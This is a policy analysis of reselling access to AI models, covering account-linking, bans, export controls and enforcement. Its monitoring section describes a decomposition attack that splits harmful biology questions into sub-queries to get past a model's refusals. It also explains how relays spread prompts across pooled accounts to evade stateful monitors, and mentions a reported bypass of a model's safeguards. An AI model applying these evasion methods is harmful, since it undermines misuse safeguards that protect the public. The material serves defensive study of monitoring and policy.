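Accounts can also share an origin, such as a payment card or network address. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* lists shared payments and synchronised accounts among DeepSeek's tactics. This is a second-hand summary, but it makes sense to check for shared payments. If a provider confirms that one account is resold, it can examine every other account paid for with the same card, including those whose use looks ordinary.

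### Sharing findings between companies

One provider may see only part of a reseller's business, because many relays use several cloud platforms and sell several companies' models.

Suppose a reseller uses one company card to pay for 15 accounts at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI and ten at Google. If Anthropic discovers the resale and shares an identifier for the card, OpenAI and Google can immediately examine the other 25 accounts. Without that identifier, each would have to discover the resale itself.

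Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. They founded the forum, an industry body, with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information about risks. It also recommends learning from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience sharing information about threats. AI companies probably have good reasons to be careful, since they compete with each other and the evidence may include customers' personal data.

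Sharing findings between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a university to a relay and two others copy the ban, the university loses access to all three. Providers should therefore check their own records before closing accounts based on a shared finding.

### Offices, classrooms and agents

Suppose 30 students do the same programming exercise in class. The school paid for their accounts with one card, they all use the school's network, and they send almost the same prompt within ten minutes. The accounts look linked, but nobody has resold anything. An office that buys separate subscriptions for its staff can look much the same.

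Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Identity Amortization*, a paper on the cost of creating many accounts, that shared resources don't prove the same person or group controls the accounts. They leave open how a provider can reliably group accounts without merging those of unrelated people.

A match on several signs of resale is less conclusive than it seems. If each of three signs wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts, and the errors are independent, only eight honest accounts in a million will match all three. But accounts in classrooms and offices tend to match all three together. If one honest account in a thousand belongs to such a group, about 1,000 in a million will match.

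Heavy use is also a weaker sign of resale when customers run software agents. These agents make unrelated customers look alike, because a popular coding tool adds the same instructions to everyone's requests. A provider that compares prompts has to ignore this shared text.

A school can usually explain its accounts in one email, so the provider should ask before banning them. It can then move the school to a plan meant for groups. While waiting for a reply, the provider could slow a suspicious account down, which harms an honest customer much less than a ban would.

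### Monitoring that remembers past requests

A provider can require credentials, as Wybitul proposes. It can also keep track of each user's past requests to catch people who split a dangerous task across several of them. Researchers call this stateful monitoring. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*.

They first needed questions that a weak model couldn't answer and a well-guarded model would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing set to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

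When the researchers put these questions directly to GPT-5, it refused almost all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. They then had a weak model split each question into smaller ones, send those to GPT-5, and combine the answers. This gave the right answer 50.6% of the time, although the weak model alone did no better than guessing. The best method that didn't split the question reached 18.7%.

Next they tested whether a monitor could detect this attack. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard filter that judged each prompt separately scored only 0.60 on the split questions. Training the filter on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

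The stateful monitor works in four steps:

1. A filter scores each new prompt for harm.
2. The system saves the user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 in the experiment, however old they are.
3. A second model reads the saved prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the system refuses that user's later requests.

Saving a user's most suspicious prompts works better than saving the most recent ones. If the monitor kept only recent prompts, ordinary requests would soon replace the suspicious ones.

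When Llama-3-70B read the saved prompts, memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. For a much smaller model, memory raised it only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory therefore seems to help most when the model is capable. Llama-3-70B is old by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably do better.

Even so, most of the alarms were false. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct when Brown and colleagues set each monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases.

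| Share of an attacker's prompts that are harmful | Correct alarms without memory | Correct alarms with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18% |

(The paper also lists a "false positive rate" for each result. It always equals one minus the share of correct alarms, so it seems to be the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged.)

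Memory makes a large difference when an attacker also sends many ordinary requests. But if more than four in five alarms are false, a provider should use them to choose accounts for human review rather than to ban people automatically.

A real provider's results could be better or worse. The harmless prompts in the test were questions about related subjects, which are harder to distinguish from an attack than a request for help with an email. But attackers are presumably much rarer among real customers. The researchers also assembled their users from sets of prompts rather than observing real people.

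The monitor depends on the provider tracing all of a person's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread requests over several accounts, but point out that the attacker would have to keep opening accounts and finding different ways to pay and pass verification, and that the switching may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain so that such monitoring works better.

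A relay removes much of this burden because it already has a pool of accounts and may spread each customer's prompts across them. Suppose a customer sends ten revealing prompts through a pool of 20 accounts. If she used a single account of her own, the monitor would probably save all ten. In the pool, most accounts receive one or none, mixed with other people's work.

If the provider has already linked the 20 accounts, it can keep one record for the whole group and see the ten prompts together. It still won't know which of the relay's customers wrote them, so it can act only against the group.

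Anthropic's Clio system sorts millions of conversation snippets into clusters and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note that its developers published no measurements of how well it does this.

### What a ban costs a reseller

Anthropic said of the networks that resell Claude that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The new account costs money, so a ban hurts the reseller if it comes before the old account has earned back what it cost.

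Suppose an account costs a, yields v a day after running costs, and lasts L days on average. It makes a profit when:

v × L > a

For example, a reseller might buy a $100 monthly Claude plan and pay $10 for an identity check, so a is $110. Dobrushskiy estimates that usage on that plan is worth about $75 a day at list price. If the reseller sells all of it at 15% of list price and has no other costs, v is about $11, and the account breaks even after ten days.

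| Average life of an account | Revenue | Profit or loss | Resale price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $330 | $220 profit | 5% of list price |
| 20 days | $220 | $110 profit | 7% |
| 10 days | $110 | none | 15% |
| 5 days | $55 | $55 loss | 29% |
| 1 day | $11 | $99 loss | 147% |

If the provider cuts the accounts' average life from 30 days to 20, the reseller loses half its profit but stays in business. At five days, the reseller has to charge almost twice as much or stop. Bans therefore work rather like a tax on resold access, and probably deter casual users more than people who depend on Claude.

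In this example, making accounts more expensive has much less effect than finding them sooner. If the identity check cost $20 instead of $10, the break-even point would move only from 10 days to 11. To make an account that lasts 30 days unprofitable, the check would have to cost $230.

The cost of opening an account matters much more when the account comes with free credit. Suppose it costs 30 cents to create an account with $5 of credit, which a relay sells for 50 cents in one afternoon. A ban the next morning costs the reseller nothing. For a ban to prevent the sale, the provider has to delay the credit or catch the account within hours.

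At the other extreme, suppose a front company costs $10,000 to set up and earns $500 a day. It breaks even after 20 days and takes in more than $180,000 if it lasts a year. A provider can easily justify having an employee spend a day investigating such a customer.

A ban takes away only the allowance the reseller hasn't yet used. Weekly usage limits make bans more effective because a reseller can't use up a month's allowance in the first few days. Refunds weaken a ban by returning part of the reseller's costs, but refusing all refunds would be unfair to customers banned by mistake.

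If a provider catches one in ten of a reseller's remaining accounts each day, the accounts last about ten days on average. If it catches one in five, they last about five days. A stricter detector will usually also flag more classrooms and offices, so the provider has to weigh the extra cost to resellers against the harm to honest customers.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because a total such as Anthropic's 11.4 million can rise either when detection improves or when resellers open more accounts. Better measures would be the average lifespan of resold accounts, which a provider could estimate from its own records, and the price of replacements, which it could estimate from sellers' advertisements.

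### Accounts that share a resource

A provider that requires a phone number for every account can easily overestimate what an account costs a reseller if it assumes the reseller buys a new number each time. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki and colleagues work out what happens when several accounts share one number.

Suppose a number costs K and can support m accounts, and each account also has a separate cost c. An account with its own number costs K + c. If m accounts share the number, each costs K/m + c.

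The paper's example uses prices from a 2014 study of phone-verified Google accounts. The cheapest SIM cards cost $0.14 each. The separate costs, for an email address and for solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, came to $0.0057 per account. If one card serves five accounts, the figures are:

- With its own card, an account costs $0.14 + $0.0057 = $0.1457.
- With a shared card, it costs $0.14/5 + $0.0057 = $0.0337.

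The provider's estimate would therefore be 4.3 times too high, or only 1.6 times too high if SIM cards cost $0.42, the top of the reported range. The ratio changes because someone who wants a single account can buy a one-time verification code for $0.14 instead of a SIM card.

These prices are more than a decade old, and the paper uses them to test its method, not to estimate current costs. When Maleki and colleagues used US and UK code prices from 2024 and 2025, the overestimate ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 times, but they left the other old inputs unchanged. The 2014 study had found that numbers supporting five or more accounts were behind 58% of abusive accounts, but Google had not set a limit of five accounts per card.

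Market prices at the time were consistent with sellers using one phone number to verify several accounts. Sellers offered verified Google accounts for as little as $0.085, when opening one with its own number would have cost $0.1457. A cheaper source of numbers would also explain the low price.

Maleki and colleagues then compare ways to fix the problem. The table uses the $0.42 SIM card and a reseller whose 60 accounts cost it $5.38 before any change.

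| Change | Extra cost to the reseller | Extra cost to an honest person with one account | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time codes cost 1 cent more | none | $0.01 | 1.74 times |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | $0.12 | none | 1.59 times |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 times |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | none | 1.32 times |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | none | none |

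Making one-time codes more expensive is the worst option, because only honest people buy them in this example. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works best. A limit of three removes the whole advantage of sharing with the $0.42 card, but the limit would have to be one with the $0.14 card. The disadvantage, which the model leaves out, is that a family with one phone may need several accounts.

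Relaxing such a limit can make abuse much cheaper. In 2023 Tor, an anonymity network run on volunteers' servers, raised its limit from two servers per internet address to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to control a quarter of the servers in one important role, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a server. They don't claim that anyone took advantage of the change.

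For AI accounts, the effect of sharing depends on how much of the cost a reseller can spread across accounts. In the earlier example, that might be only the $10 identity check. If one check served five accounts, each account would cost $102 instead of $110, and the break-even point would barely change.

Sharing a phone number and payment card between accounts is much more useful to resellers when the accounts are free. Suppose a provider offers credit that resells for 50 cents and estimates that opening an account costs 60 cents, including 55 cents for the number and card. It would conclude that resale loses money. But if five accounts share the number and card, each costs only 16 cents to open and makes a profit of 34 cents.

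OpenAI's verification rule is a sharing limit of one, applied to the person, who is probably harder to replace than a phone number.

Sharing is also risky for the reseller, because a provider that finds one resold account can use the shared number to find the other four. With the $0.14 card, sharing cuts the cost of an account by 77%, so the reseller still gains if accounts that share a card last at least about a quarter as long as accounts that don't.

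The monthly cost of an account similarly falls the longer it lasts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Identity Creation* that an account that costs K to create and lasts T months costs K/T a month. If it lasts long enough, it will repay any one-time cost. A free account whose allowance renews every month is especially attractive to a reseller, who pays the creation cost once and collects the allowance each month.

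They propose requiring each account's owner to complete a calculation in every period, before a shared deadline. Using more processors can't speed up the calculation, so someone with 20,000 accounts would need thousands of processors running at once. But the processor time costs less than a cent per account a month, which would hardly trouble a reseller who earns $11 a day from each one. Paid AI accounts already have a recurring cost in the monthly fee, and a repeated identity check would probably be more effective than the calculation.

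### Bans in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They measure safeguards by how long it takes to get past them.

Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, paid for defeating the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests the model has fulfilled against the effort spent.

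The developer tests bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to try the other safeguards. In the main test, it leaves accounts open, but tells a red team member when it would have banned them and adds time to that member's total. To decide how much time to add, it has a second red team try to get past the KYC checks and open new accounts.

The result goes into a simple equation. If someone needs r requests and could make Q a day without safeguards, the total time is:

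t = r/Q + E(r)

E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards, including the time that bans add.

Suppose a plan requires 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, an attacker could make five a day and finish in 20 days. Getting past the filters adds half a day per request, or 50 days. The developer bans the attacker after every ten requests, and each new account takes three days to obtain, which adds another 30 days and brings the total to 100.

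If the attacker can buy a replacement account in an hour, the ten bans add only ten hours, and the total falls to just over 70 days. After 70 days, the attacker has fulfilled nearly all 100 requests instead of 70. An attacker using a relay that switches accounts automatically might lose no time to bans.

The next step in the model is to estimate how many would-be attackers would persist for that long. If 5% would persist for 100 days and 10% for 70, then resale that cuts the time needed from 100 days to 70 doubles the number who finish. These percentages are invented, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

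Resale would break several of the assumptions behind the case:

- **New accounts are hard to get.** The developer expects KYC checks to slow down a banned novice and probably raise suspicion. If the novice buys an account that a stand-in has verified, the check does neither.
- **Time is what matters.** The model treats time as the only thing through which the assistant affects risk, but resale lets an attacker spend money instead. The paper's novice has up to $30,000. At the $180 that one shop charged for a Claude Max account, that would buy 166 accounts.
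- **Suspicious requests lead to a ban.** The developer suspends, warns and finally bans a user who keeps making such requests. If a relay spreads them over many accounts, none may attract enough attention.
- **Attempts are independent.** Customers of one relay use the same pool of accounts. If the relay stays open, they can all continue, and if the provider closes it, they all have to stop. This may not change the average risk much, but it makes several successful attacks at once more likely.

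Clymer and colleagues' red team can use the same black markets as a novice, and experts adjust the results for anything the team can't legally do. A developer could therefore include resale in the ban test.

However, the paper says the developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of KYC checks. That seems wrong if people can buy accounts, because the price and delivery time can change while the checks stay the same. The developer should repeat the ban test while the model is in use, as the paper recommends for the main test.

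As a last resort, the developer can restrict access when the estimated risk gets too high. Withdrawing the model from everyone would also cut off relays, but limiting it to verified customers might not, since resellers could already hold some of the verified accounts.

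## Government limits on who may use a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers, three days after releasing them. The US government had forbidden Anthropic to serve foreigners without a licence, and the company couldn't tell which of its customers were foreigners. The restriction was the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to frontier AI models, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

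### From release to suspension

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. In *Emergency Pod*, a ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider (2026) says Amazon's chief executive phoned the Trump administration about the matter the day before the order.

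The government and Anthropic describe what happened next differently. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent an export control letter when that failed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no request to pause. Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

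The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

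Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, so the company did not know what evidence the government had.

### How access returned

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, attackers could already get most of what the bypass gave them elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged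 Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed some customers to use Mythos 5 again. Its second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who the users were, because it could name Mythos's customers but not the millions of people who might use Fable.

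Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including proactively looking for security problems.

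Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic may have changed nothing, because foreign nationals no longer needed a licence once the Commerce Department withdrew the controls.

### Why Anthropic couldn't check nationality

Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card can suggest where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had introduced identity checks in April, but only for a small number of users.

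Anthropic couldn't have extended those checks to everyone in an evening. It described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking even 100 million of them in 90 minutes would have required more than 18,000 checks a second. At Wybitul's estimate of just under $2 each, the checks would have cost almost $200 million.

A passport wouldn't always have shown whether someone was a "foreign person" either. US export rules define the term as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with some exceptions, such as refugees. If two engineers with Brazilian passports worked in Boston, one with a green card and the other with a temporary work visa, only the second would have needed a licence.

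Business customers made the problem harder because a company may send requests from employees in several countries under a single API key. Anthropic would have had to rely on each company to identify its own staff.

If Anthropic had kept the models available to verified Americans, the rule would have been easy to evade. A Canadian programmer could have asked an American colleague to enter her question, and brokers would have had a reason to recruit Americans as stand-ins. Suspending access for everyone prevented this, because nobody had access to share. But it also took the models away from the American companies the government was trying to protect.

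### The licence requirement

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain sensitive items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes lists of these items so that companies can check whether a rule applies to them.

BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. This is faster than issuing a public rule, which would take months. The speed is valuable if a dangerous model is already on sale, but other developers can't easily tell which capabilities would lead BIS to send them a similar letter.

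The order also relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to France, because she could take the knowledge home. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed export rules because of the effect on American businesses.

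Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia.

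The second rule covers particular countries, while the order applied worldwide, including to Canada and Japan. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce has a reasonable answer, since people in permitted countries often pass access on to people in restricted ones. A rule that named only China and Russia would leave resellers in Singapore free to buy. But the risk of resale is a weak reason to bar a Canadian programmer whose American employer can vouch for her.

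IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the government wanted to stop a model it thought unsafe and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, not because it particularly wanted to cut off allies. That would explain why the order restricted people by nationality, even though it was prompted by a flaw in the model's safeguards that an American criminal could have exploited just as easily as a foreign one.

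Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the process in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the law requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other models, including those with published weights, against the same standard.

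### Whether answering a request is an export

Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable to fix a program, and Anthropic's servers in the United States send back 20 lines of corrected code. The model's weights stay on the servers. To require a licence for this under the letter's theory, Commerce has to show that the model is controlled technology and that answering the request releases that technology to the developer.

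It is uncertain whether Fable and Mythos count as technology under export law, which defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify any item for which either model is needed. A rule from January 2025 did control the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration doesn't enforce it.

The second point is harder for Commerce because BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, as long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

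Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that, under a 2016 rule, theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. Someone who uses Fable receives only its answers and never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. If a laboratory can train a similar model on enough of Fable's answers, those answers would carry some of the technology abroad. The essay compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

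The risk of distillation also doesn't make every foreigner's request an export of the model, which is what Commerce would need to show. A laboratory needs a great many answers to train a model this way, whereas the developer in Toronto has received 20 lines of code. The risk might justify limiting the volume of requests or banning particular laboratories.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that an individual answer might count as technology. A model's explanation of how to make a controlled missile part, for example, could contain information that the law restricts. This theory avoids the argument about weights, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it wouldn't cover a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

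Commerce's position is strongest for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights probably releases technology. For ordinary customers, the objectors seem to have the better argument under the existing rules, especially since BIS's guidance supports them. A court might still have deferred heavily to the government on national security.

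Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains why export rules are hard to apply to hosted models. The rules assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another. A hosted model is a continuous service, so a rule written for a single shipment has to cover millions of short exchanges.

### The Legion lawsuit

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, gave a court the chance to decide these questions. The company's product depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that the company sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company called the harm to its business "existential".

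Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic restrictions. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether API access is an export. Another provider that receives such a letter would face the same uncertainty and probably comply first because of the penalties. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning could extend to any company that offers AI through the cloud, though Commerce may have meant to cover only models with dangerous cyber capabilities. The firm suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds so that every developer would know the limit.

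### Duties to identify customers

A government can't easily restrict particular users unless someone is required to identify them. Most proposals would put this duty on companies that rent out computers rather than companies that sell access to a model.

In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for the largest customers of cloud companies. These companies would have to identify anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. This would help a government notice a laboratory training its own model on American chips. It would do little about people who use a chatbot such as Claude, because they don't rent chips.

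The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would require American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so renting a server would count, but using a hosted chatbot generally wouldn't.

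Such a rule could still help identify who runs relays. Team Cymru found a cluster of more than 300 relays on servers in the United States. If the operators were foreign and rented those servers directly, the hosting companies would have to identify them. Investigators would then have a name to start from, though the rule wouldn't reveal the relays' customers, and an operator could move to a host in another country.

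The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that the AI reporting requirement was based on. The requirement to identify customers was based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

Congress has considered a third measure, the Remote Access Security Act. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their physical export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, wrote that the bill then awaited action by the Senate Banking Committee, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June.

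The main purpose of the Remote Access Security Act is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they can't legally buy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose.

| Measure | Main subject | Would it cover use of a hosted model? | Status |
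|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme (2023) | Customers renting very large amounts of computing power | No | A research proposal |
| Commerce's proposed rule (January 2024) | Foreign customers of cloud infrastructure | Generally not | Unfinished when the Biden administration left office |
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Remote access to controlled items | Possibly, if BIS treats the model as a controlled item | Passed the House; pending in June 2026 |

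None of these measures would by itself require Anthropic or OpenAI to identify everyone who uses a chatbot. The House bill would give BIS new powers, but BIS would still have to write rules to use them.

The bill also bears on the dispute over the June order. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress wouldn't be considering a new power over remote access if BIS already had one. That is a fair point, but legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims, and a pending bill can't settle what current law means. If Congress passes the House version, Commerce will have a much stronger basis for the next order of this kind.

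### Government access before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order created a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine certain models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the process covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

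If government testers with early access find a serious flaw a month before release, the developer can fix it without taking a model away from millions of people. Agencies can also use the time to repair their own systems.

The process may not really be voluntary. McGuire thinks the June letter showed that it is effectively mandatory, because a company that declines knows what Commerce can do. HSF Kramer raises the same doubt and points out that Anthropic had cooperated by giving the government a preview of its model. The company still received an order three days after release.

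Anthropic has since also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, help with testing from its own technical staff, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. It also wants regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

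### Who gets a model first

The government has also begun to influence which customers get a model first. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had previewed GPT-5.6 for the government and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners. OpenAI told the government who the partners were and called the arrangement a "short-term step".

Axios described the group as "approved customers", but OpenAI didn't say in its statement that the government had approved each one or chosen any of them. The government's role was clearer with Mythos 5, because an organisation's access depended on whether the government had put it on a list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter that lifted the licence requirement for the listed organisations. By October, Anthropic was working with the US government to review applications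 for its most permissive cyber tier.

A short list of customers makes leaks easier to investigate, and the government may know about threats that a developer doesn't. But officials could also favour companies they like, and an excluded company can't effectively challenge criteria it isn't allowed to see. Publishing the general criteria while keeping sensitive test results secret would reduce this problem without revealing much to attackers.

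Foreign organisations have the most reason to worry about losing access. The first customers to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for international partners. RUSI argues that allies learned from the episode that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and that more countries may now turn to models with published weights, including Chinese ones.

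### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act also gives a government body access to models, but on published terms. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can request information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts. These powers concern the safety of a model and its developer's compliance with the law. They don't give the AI Office a list of approved customers or require developers to check users' nationality.

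China mostly limits which services may reach its public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to people in mainland China, including those run from abroad. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can block foreign services that break the rules. An American provider that decided to accept Chinese customers would therefore still need China's permission to serve the public there.

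## Enforcement against resellers and their suppliers

Most government measures so far bind American companies. A reseller in Beijing already ignores Anthropic's terms, so giving Anthropic another rule to enforce may have little effect. But the reseller needs accounts, a place to advertise, a way to take payment and a server, and any company that supplies one of these can stop. If none of them does, a court, a prosecutor or a sanctions office may be able to act.

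News searches in early December 2026 found no lawsuit, criminal charge or sanction that year against people who resell access to AI models. The searches were brief, so they could have missed a minor case.

### Accounts and cloud contracts

The provider can act fastest, because its contract lets it close an account without going to court. The customer may never learn the reason. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who suddenly lost access to Claude Code after Anthropic announced its ID checks. He didn't know whether the new policy was the cause.

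Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own contracts with customers who use Claude through their cloud services, so they can also cut a customer off. If Anthropic bans one of the resellers' shell companies that DT Next describes but doesn't tell Amazon, the shell company may be able to keep buying access through Amazon. Anthropic could prevent this by sharing its findings with its cloud partners and requiring them to investigate within a few days.

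### Marketplaces and code hosts

A marketplace can remove a seller's listings under its own rules, and a provider can complain if the seller misuses its name or logo. Many sellers still advertise openly. Qian found in 2025 that a direct search on Chinese shopping sites turned up listings for most American models, many with large brand logos. ChatGPT was the exception, which she attributes to an explicit state crackdown that began in 2023.

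The difference suggests that these sites can hide listings when the Chinese government wants them to. It doesn't show how many sales the crackdown prevented, because some ChatGPT sellers disguised their advertisements. American providers have less influence over the sites than the Chinese government does. One of the largest sites belongs to Alibaba, whose AI laboratory Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude.

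Even American marketplaces can be slow to remove sellers. In *The Storefront Loophole*, a study of the chemicals trade, Latham (2026) found three US-registered marketplaces carrying advertisements from five Chinese companies that the US government had already sanctioned or indicted, or whose websites it had targeted for seizure. A seller that loses its own website can therefore still find customers through a marketplace.

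Code hosts could remove the advertisements for resold access that appear alongside the free software most relays use. Removing the software itself would be less reasonable, because a company can use it to manage its own staff's requests, and programmers have already made thousands of copies. A provider also can't use an ordinary copyright complaint against a program that someone else wrote.

### Payment services

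Money changes hands twice. The customer pays the reseller, and the reseller pays the provider.

American authorities have little control over the first payment when it goes through a Chinese app in yuan. They have more influence over cryptocurrency, because the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze coins held at a particular address. But most of the services Chainalysis surveyed didn't accept cryptocurrency, so freezing coins wouldn't affect them.

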